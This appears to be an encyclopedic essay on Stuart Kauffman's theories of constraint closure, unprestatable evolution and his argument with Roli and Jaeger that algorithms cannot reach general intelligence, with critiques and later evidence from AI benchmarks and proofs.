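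Kauffman explains the need for a cycle with an imaginary machine. A cannon fires a ball at a paddle wheel, the wheel winds up a rope, the rope lifts a bucket from a well, and the water runs down to a bean field. A second charge of powder will not water the beans again unless someone first fetches the ball and lowers the bucket. In the same way, a cell cannot make use of food unless it can reset itself.

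The cannon also illustrates what Kauffman means by a constraint. Powder that explodes in the open scatters its energy in all directions, whereas a barrel directs much of that energy into moving the ball. Work, in this sense, is the release of energy in only a few directions, so it requires a constraint. Unlike a cannon, a cell builds its own constraints. In constraint closure, constraints A, B and C channel processes 1, 2 and 3, which rebuild A, B and C. A cell's membrane, for example, confines the molecules whose reactions produce more membrane.

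In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, an interview with Gardels, Kauffman concludes that a cell has no software separate from its hardware, because DNA works only within a system that already maintains itself. DNA does depend on the cell in this way, but that alone does not prevent a program from describing what the cell does.

Kauffman's term "Kantian whole" comes from Immanuel Kant's account of organisms. In a Kantian whole, the parts and the whole depend on each other for their existence and sustain each other. An autocatalytic set is a Kantian whole because each of its molecules needs the others in order to form, whereas a crystal is not, because its atoms would exist without it.

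This lets Kauffman define function without appealing to a designer. The function of a part is whichever of its effects helps keep the whole in existence. A heart pumps blood, makes sounds and shakes the fluid in the sac around it, but only the pumping keeps the animal alive. One might object that heart sounds would also count as a function, since they help a doctor save a patient. Kauffman can accept this, because his account of evolution depends on side effects acquiring uses.

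*Investigations* also developed the idea of the adjacent possible, which is everything that could come into being in one step from what exists now. A meteorite that fell at Murchison in Australia contains more than 14,000 kinds of organic molecule, and by Kauffman's account hundreds of thousands more are one reaction away. Each new molecule makes others possible in turn. Making every possible protein of 200 amino acids just once would take 10^39 times the present age of the universe, even if every particle took part at the fastest rate physics allows. The universe therefore can never make every possible complex thing, and which ones exist depends on history. A chemist could in principle list the molecules one step away from those in the meteorite, but Kauffman came to believe that no such list is possible for living things.

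### The argument that no law entails evolution

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that evolution has no phase space, or set of possible states, that anyone could specify in advance. Kauffman calls such a process unprestatable. By contrast, to work out how seven billiard balls will roll, a physicist first specifies every combination of positions and momenta the balls could have. The laws of motion, the starting state and the edges of the table then logically imply, or entail, the path. Physicists may be unable to predict the path in practice, because a tiny error in the starting state can grow very large, and single quantum measurements have random results, but in both cases they know the possible states beforehand.

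Their first premise is that a part of an organism has many effects, of which only some are functions. This is hard to dispute because it follows from the definition of function. They add that any of the other effects may become useful in new surroundings, a change they call a "Darwinian preadaptation". For example, water got into the lungs of some fish, and a sac containing both air and water could evolve into a swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising. Bones from the jaws of early vertebrates became bones of the middle ear. Such examples cannot prove that every such effect could become useful, but the argument requires only that new functions often arise in this way, which the fossil and anatomical evidence supports.

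The argument depends most on the next premise, that new uses cannot be listed in advance. Longo and colleagues ask whether we could name every preadaptation that might occur in humans over the next three million years, and answer, "We all say 'No'." They call the possible uses of a part indefinite in number and "unorderable", and infer that no algorithm could list them. Kauffman told Gardels that one use also cannot be deduced from another, since nothing about breathing implies buoyancy.

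These points show that people cannot write the list, but it might still exist. The lack of a natural order does not rule it out. Sentences have no natural order either, yet a computer can print every possible string of letters, starting with the shortest. Any use that anyone could describe in words will appear somewhere in the printout, along with a great deal of nonsense. Listing only the real uses would require a procedure for picking them out, and the 2012 argument contains no proof that such a procedure is impossible.

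The point about deduction has a similar weakness. A physicist would start from the density of a sac of air and water rather than its use as a lung, and could deduce its buoyancy from that density. Kauffman's best reply is that physics has no term for "use". A physicist can work out what the sac does, but which of its effects will matter depends on the animal and its surroundings.

A further difficulty is that an organism's niche takes shape together with the organism, whereas the edges of a billiard table are there before the balls roll. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in one, although selection had not favoured the bladder for that reason. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm but does not cause it. This is a good description of how organisms create opportunities for one another, but it leaves open the earlier question of whether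 those opportunities were calculable in principle.

From this they conclude that evolution keeps adding new variables to its own phase space, so nobody can write equations for it and no law entails it. One objection is that the atoms had positions and momenta before and after the first swim bladder evolved, so at the atomic level the phase space never changed. Longo and colleagues reply that scientists choose a space to suit their theory. People studying heat engines chose pressure, volume and temperature and ignored the particles, and a theory of evolution likewise needs organs and functions.

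That reply justifies the biologist's choice of variables, but it does not show that the laws of atoms fail to determine the outcome. Random quantum mutations may leave it undetermined, but the authors say that quantum randomness does not change the set of possible states. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, Kauffman claims that we can write no laws of motion and concludes, "Evolution is therefore entailed by no laws at all." That conclusion needs a further argument, because our inability to write such laws does not show that no laws entail evolution.

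### What a finite system allows

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, assumes that the microscopic phase space is fixed and asks whether future large-scale variables could still be impossible to state in advance. A large-scale description groups microscopic states, as a temperature groups countless arrangements of molecules. Two on/off switches, for example, have four states, which can be grouped in 15 ways. One variable might record only the first switch, and another only the second.

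Palessandro separates two properties that Kauffman's term runs together:

- A system is formally prestatable if a procedure can generate a vocabulary of basic distinctions from which one can build every description the problem allows, using finitely many distinctions each time.
- It is dynamically prestatable if, given such a vocabulary, a procedure can decide for each variable whether it will ever become relevant.

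Ordinary prediction asks what value a variable will have. Dynamical prestatability concerns which variables a prediction will need at all.

A finite deterministic system with known rules has both properties. Its states allow only finitely many groupings, so a computer could list them all, though ten states can already be grouped in 115,975 ways. The system must also eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, as Kauffman's gene networks do when they fall into attractors, so one can follow it until it repeats and note which variables mattered. This procedure would find the answer, but it might need more time and memory than any real computer has, in which case Palessandro calls the system "operationally unprestatable".

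Formal prestatability can fail in an infinite system because the system has more groupings than there are whole numbers, while a vocabulary that a procedure generates one item at a time can produce only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers. Palessandro gives this result little weight because most of those groupings have no apparent physical meaning.

The failure of dynamical prestatability is more interesting. Palessandro imagines an endless row of binary digits and an observer who wants to predict only the first, the readout. At each step, a mechanism either copies one of the other digits into the readout or sets the readout to zero. Each of the other digits is relevant only when the mechanism is about to copy it. The vocabulary for describing the system is complete and simple because it consists of the digits.

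In one version, the mechanism selects the hidden digits in order. The relevant variables never stop changing, but anyone can predict when each will matter. In the other version, the mechanism runs every possible computer program, switching between them after each step so that all of them get a turn. Program n receives the number n as input, and when it halts, the mechanism selects digit n. Digit n therefore becomes relevant if and only if program n halts.

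The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually halt or run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm can solve it for every program. If one could, someone could use it to write a program D that takes a number n, checks whether program n halts when given n, and does the opposite, running forever if program n halts and halting if it does not. D has its own number, and when given that number, it would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction. So no algorithm can decide, for every digit, whether it will ever become relevant. If a digit does become relevant, an observer who waits long enough will see it happen, but no general method can establish that a digit never will.

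Palessandro's result gives a precise meaning to Kauffman's claim that unprestatable is stronger than unpredictable. It also shows that an unprestatable system can obey laws completely, because a fixed rule determines every step of the second version, and a computer with unlimited memory could run it. Even if the living world is unprestatable in this sense, a law could still entail its evolution. Nobody has shown that evolution resembles this model, which Palessandro built to make the point. If the Earth's living things can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, a complete list of their possible forms exists, although nobody could write it out.

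### Laws after 2012

The claim that no law entails evolution departs sharply from Kauffman's early models. A random network has a fixed number of genes, so all its possible states and cell types are set from the start. The chains in his origin-of-life model are equally easy to list. By 2012 he was denying that the possibilities for evolution as a whole could be listed in advance.

Kauffman still argued for some kinds of laws. About half of *Beyond Reductionism Twice* defends the "formal cause laws" that he also invoked in his reply to Horgan. His main example is the theory of autocatalytic sets, which predicts that such a set will appear above a certain diversity of molecules, without tracking individual reactions. This is compatible with the 2012 argument, since a law could make self-reproducing chemistry likely without implying anything about swim bladders. His earlier proposal that selection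 tends to bring living systems to the edge of chaos is harder to reconcile with that argument, because it is a general claim about where evolution leads.

Kauffman developed these ideas for general readers in several books. *Reinventing the Sacred* (2008) rejects the view that physics can explain everything and proposes "God" as a name for the creativity of nature. *Humanity in a Creative Universe* (2016) extends the argument to mind, the economy and culture, and *A World Beyond Physics* (2019) is a short account of the origin and evolution of life, centred on constraint closure. The Gardels interview announces a forthcoming book, *Origins: Cosmos, Life, Mind*. It presents the failure of entailing laws in biology as a "Third Transition in Science", beyond the physics of Newton and quantum mechanics.

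## The argument against algorithmic general intelligence, with Andrea Roli

In 2012 Kauffman and his co-authors argued that nobody could list in advance the uses a lung or a jawbone would acquire through evolution. He later made the same claim about tools in his argument about AI. He developed that argument with Andrea Roli, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, and Johannes Jaeger, then at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. They published it as *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022).

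The three state that they contributed equally, but some of the ideas can be traced to earlier work by Kauffman and Jaeger. Kauffman had written in 1976 that how we divide a thing into parts depends on what we take it to be doing. Someone who thinks a car is for transport will pick out the wheels and the engine, while someone who thinks it is for frying eggs will pick out the hot metal. Jaeger had argued that only systems able to act for themselves can evolve as organisms do. Roli was the only computer scientist of the three.

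### The argument in five steps

The definition of general intelligence comes from Roitblat's book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020). It includes reasoning and learning, but also common sense, handling ambiguity, creating new ways to represent knowledge, and choosing one's own goals. By this definition, a machine that solved every problem people gave it would still fall short. The argument then runs as follows:

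1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and exploit new affordances, the opportunities or obstacles that the surroundings present to an agent in view of its goals. Someone who plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape has found several.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. An engine block can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts on its corners. Its use as a paperweight implies nothing about coconuts.
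3. An algorithm works by deduction within a predefined set of categories, so it cannot find a use that its categories do not already contain.
4. Only self-maintaining organisms, which Kauffman calls Kantian wholes, have goals. Nothing is an opportunity for a system without goals.
5. Therefore no algorithm can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), even if it controls a robot.

Roli and colleagues illustrate the third step with a planning program, which looks for a series of actions that leads to a goal. The program can work out that an engine block will open a coconut only if it already has three pieces of information: the block has hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. They compare a program to a box of Lego. The bricks allow a vast number of combinations, but these all follow from the bricks' shapes, which a person with sticky tape and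 a cutter can ignore.

A robot seems better placed because it can learn that the engine block is hard by bumping into it, but it would not know that hardness matters for opening the nut and that moving the block to the left does not. If opening the nut takes several steps, and no single step brings a measurable improvement, the robot cannot tell whether it is getting closer and has to rely on luck.

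Roli and colleagues extend the argument to evolution inside computers. In the simulation Avida, pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete, and some become predators or parasites. So far, such simulations have eventually stopped gaining complexity. They attribute this to the simulations' fixed categories, since a digital organism can feed only on what the simulation already treats as possible food. The small size of the simulated worlds might also explain it.

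Kauffman and Roli published a separate argument about quantum physics and the mind in *What Is Consciousness?* (2021), but the 2022 argument does not depend on it. In the 2022 paper, choosing a goal requires no awareness or nervous system, and even bacteria can do it.

### Their replies to objections, and AI risk

Roli and colleagues anticipate that readers will object by pointing to deep learning, in which networks find patterns that nobody programmed. They answer that a network's design and training data implicitly fix its categories, and that people choose the measure of success. They also address the objection that AI often surprises its makers, attributing the surprise to our limited ability to follow the computation. Some programs can be predicted only by running them, but they are still algorithms.

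They partly accept the objection that future technology may overcome these limits. Their conclusion applies only to Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer running a program, and they allow that it might not apply to robots built from living cells.

They call it a "quite serious" objection that nobody may be able to distinguish real agency from a good imitation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They respond that their theory also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, and so explains more than a theory that treats organisms as input-output devices. This is a reason to prefer their account of organisms, but it does not identify any task at which an imitation would fail.

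They call fears of AGI as an existential threat "greatly exaggerated", because a machine without desires would have no wish to replace us. An AGI that did choose its own goals would by definition not be aligned with our interests, they write, and people might be unable to control it. They consider rules for today's AI urgent, and describe the real danger as "not Skynet, but Facebook", meaning the harm that narrow algorithms do to society and human agency. Their argument addresses only the danger from machines with motives of their own. They accept that algorithms may become powerful and fairly general. Such a system could do great damage while pursuing a goal a person gave it.

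### Categories, memory and goals

The third premise is true of the planning program, because a programmer wrote its categories. A trained network instead forms its categories during training, as millions or billions of numbers are adjusted until its output fits the training data. One can still call them predefined in the broad sense that the design and the data limit what the network can learn, but then the premise excludes very little, since people can use even a fixed alphabet to describe uses that nobody has thought of yet.

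The argument also conflates two meanings of "deductive". Each step of a computation follows from the program and its input, as a conclusion follows from premises, but that does not make the output a deduction about engine blocks. A weather program follows strict rules, but its forecast is still a guess about the weather and may be wrong. A network's output can likewise be a guess that a heavy object with corners will crack a nut, although the network contains no rule to that effect.

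A program also doesn't need a complete list of uses to find one. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, defends the view that human intelligence is computation against a related argument by Landgrebe and Smith. They argue that brains cannot be computers because people cope with systems too complex for any computer to model adequately. This assumes that a computer needs an adequate model to cope, much as Kauffman's argument assumes that a program needs a complete list to find a use. Yet evolution finds new uses without a list. Kauffman told Gardels that it "stumbles upon and sometimes seizes" them, which is close to the reliance on luck that he and his co-authors criticize in the robot.

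Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They also concede that a formal model of an organism can always be extended to include a behaviour it missed, though this process never ends. If so, some program can perform each behaviour, but no single program can perform them all. This is weaker than their central claim that "not all organismic behaviors are Turing-computable". A program that learns may also be able to extend its own model.

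Roli and colleagues also write that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions come partly from the "historicity" of its internal organization. By this they mean constraint closure, in which an organism's past work built its present parts. A language model's past also affects its present, since its weights store the results of training and its context window holds the conversation so far, but no language model makes its own chips. This is a real difference in how the two stay in existence, but they do not show why a system must build itself in order to find a use for an engine block.

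In practice, a large language model does not always give the same output for the same input. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* describes how tiny numerical errors grow as they pass through a network, and proposes that the resulting unrepeatable behaviour could be a basis for real novelty. But random variation alone does not give a system a goal or a history of building itself.

On the fourth premise, finding a use does require a goal, but the goal can be someone else's. Plumbers improvise to stop leaks in other people's houses. Roli and colleagues could answer that plumbers have needs of their own, and that anyone learns to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones by having needs. But training also rewards a network for picking out relevant features, and tests can measure how well it does so. In an example from *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), a user interrupts a language model's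 story to say that it is not creative, and the model works out how to adapt its approach to meet the user's standard.

A machine that wants nothing still cannot choose its own goals. Since the definition of general intelligence includes choosing goals, the fourth premise alone implies that such a machine lacks general intelligence. But this conclusion depends largely on the definition, and it doesn't establish how many problems the machine could solve.

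### Is there a sharp line between organisms and machines?

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) defends the division between organisms and machines that the fourth premise depends on. Organisms make themselves, so their first goal, staying alive, comes from within, while people supply the goals of algorithms. Code and matter are inseparable in an organism, whereas engineers keep software as independent of hardware as they can. Organisms also live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, while algorithms operate in a "small world" of well-defined data. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular mental tasks, but predicts that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

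Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, told Thought Economics that he does not like the distinction between living and non-living things. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) asks where engineered living things get their shapes and behaviour, given that they have no history of selection. He proposes that they draw on patterns in a non-physical space, like the truths of mathematics, and that such patterns shape both organisms and machines to varying degrees.

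Levin agrees with Kauffman that computation does not fully explain life. But in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* he argues that formal models do not fully describe computers either. If he is right, a limit on Turing machines may not be a limit on the physical machines people build. Levin also posits non-physical patterns, which are a much larger assumption than anything in Jaeger's account, and one can question the division between living things and machines without them.

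Jaeger is right that no current AI system makes itself. His "small world" claim is harder to defend. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe systems built around language models that search for information, run code, react to the results and sometimes write new tools for themselves. The input to such a system is always encoded as data, but it can still be scarce, ambiguous and misleading. The eye also encodes the world, as nerve signals. Nobody told organisms to stay alive, but natural selection gave them that goal, somewhat as training gives a network its goal.

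### Tests of improvised tool use

In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on about 14,000 problems much like the engine block. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 describe 3,816 household objects part by part and list more than 157,000 uses for the parts. For each problem, they chose a use, often an unusual one such as cutting open a sealed box with the tip of a key, then generated a situation in which that use was the best solution and added other objects as distractions. Each model read the situation and the properties of every part, and had to choose the right object and the right part of it.

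| Model | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 26% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 36% | 17% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57% | 12% |
| Average of all ten | 51% | 19% |

The models did better on common uses than on rare ones, and increasing model size soon stopped helping much. In the Qwen family, going from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the stricter score only from 25 to 26 per cent.

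These models improvise poorly, but Roli and colleagues claim that algorithms cannot improvise at all. The scores may also understate what the models can do, because each problem has only one accepted answer and a language model helped choose it. GPT-5.2 did badly on a test it had written itself. The leading models at the end of 2026 are newer than all ten models.

The kind of mistake the models make matters more for Kauffman's argument than their scores. In a pilot study, Qian and colleagues gave an older model 100 problems from another collection. One was to recover debris from the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken pool noodle, leaking goggles and long tongs. When they told the model to start by listing each object's parts and properties, the feasibility of its solutions rose only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5, and the judge, another language model, rated them less creative.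 *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), which extends the test to images, warns that models may suggest a plausible use without checking that the object has the properties it needs. According to the 2022 argument, algorithms will fail to come up with new uses, but these models readily suggest uses and fail to check them against the physical details.

Roli and colleagues could reply that any successful answer was already implicit in the human writing the models trained on. They argue similarly that if their robot's programmers had built in the possibility of cracking the coconut, the robot would have discovered nothing. But if every success counts as already implicit in the training text, no test of this kind could count against their claim.

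### Mathematical insight

Roli and colleagues use mathematics as an example. They accept that a finished proof is deductive, but argue that finding one takes insight and that "the insight itself is not algorithmic". They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through dark rooms and finding the light switch in each.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if the agents started from someone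 else's method, they completed a proof that nobody had published.

A defender of the 2022 argument could say that such proofs stay within a formal system. People supplied the axioms and the question, and the machines searched a space of possible proofs that already existed. But Wiles also answered an old question within established mathematics, so if his proof required an insight that no algorithm could produce, these proofs should have required one too.

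A defender of the argument can still claim that machines cannot supply new premises. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses Einstein's general relativity as a test case. He grants that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from established premises, but denies that it could arrive at the premises themselves. Franceschelli and Musolesi take a similar view. They think a physics formula that GPT-5.2 derived extends a pattern and is not a new starting point. They would accept an AI's invention of a new kind of geometry as evidence that it can produce one, though they suspect that nobody can test for this ability systematically. Zahavy differs from Kauffman in that his proposed remedy, models that learn how the physical world behaves, would still be algorithmic.

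### Unpredictable but not unprestatable

In July 2026 Kauffman and Roli restated their claim with Sauro Succi, a physicist at the Italian Institute of Technology and Harvard. Hansen and Succi had already discussed, in *A new kind of science* (2026), whether AI is turning science from a search for causes into a search for correlations.

Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, accept that there are theoretical and practical limits to predicting what an AI system will produce. They call current systems unpredictable to some extent but not unprestatable, a term they reserve for processes such as the evolution of living things and human art.

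A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word parts, writing texts 1,000 items long, has 10^5,000 possible outputs. Nobody can predict which one will appear, but the set is fixed. That set also contains every text of that length that a person could write with the same vocabulary. If human writing is unprestatable, it must be because of what the texts mean or what people do with them, and people can find new meanings and uses in a machine's text too. An algorithmic process is not necessarily prestatable either, as Palessandro's endless row of digits shows, although that example needs unlimited memory.

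The new version is more modest than the 2022 argument. It concerns current systems and which tasks suit them. In his April 2026 interview with Gardels in Noema, Kauffman saw "vast promise" in AI for monitoring ecosystems around the world and for balancing many goals that people have stated in advance. But he said that AI cannot "invent or predict new phase spaces" of the kind that living things and economies create. By his own account people cannot predict them either, so the contrast between people and machines depends on whether an algorithm can invent them.
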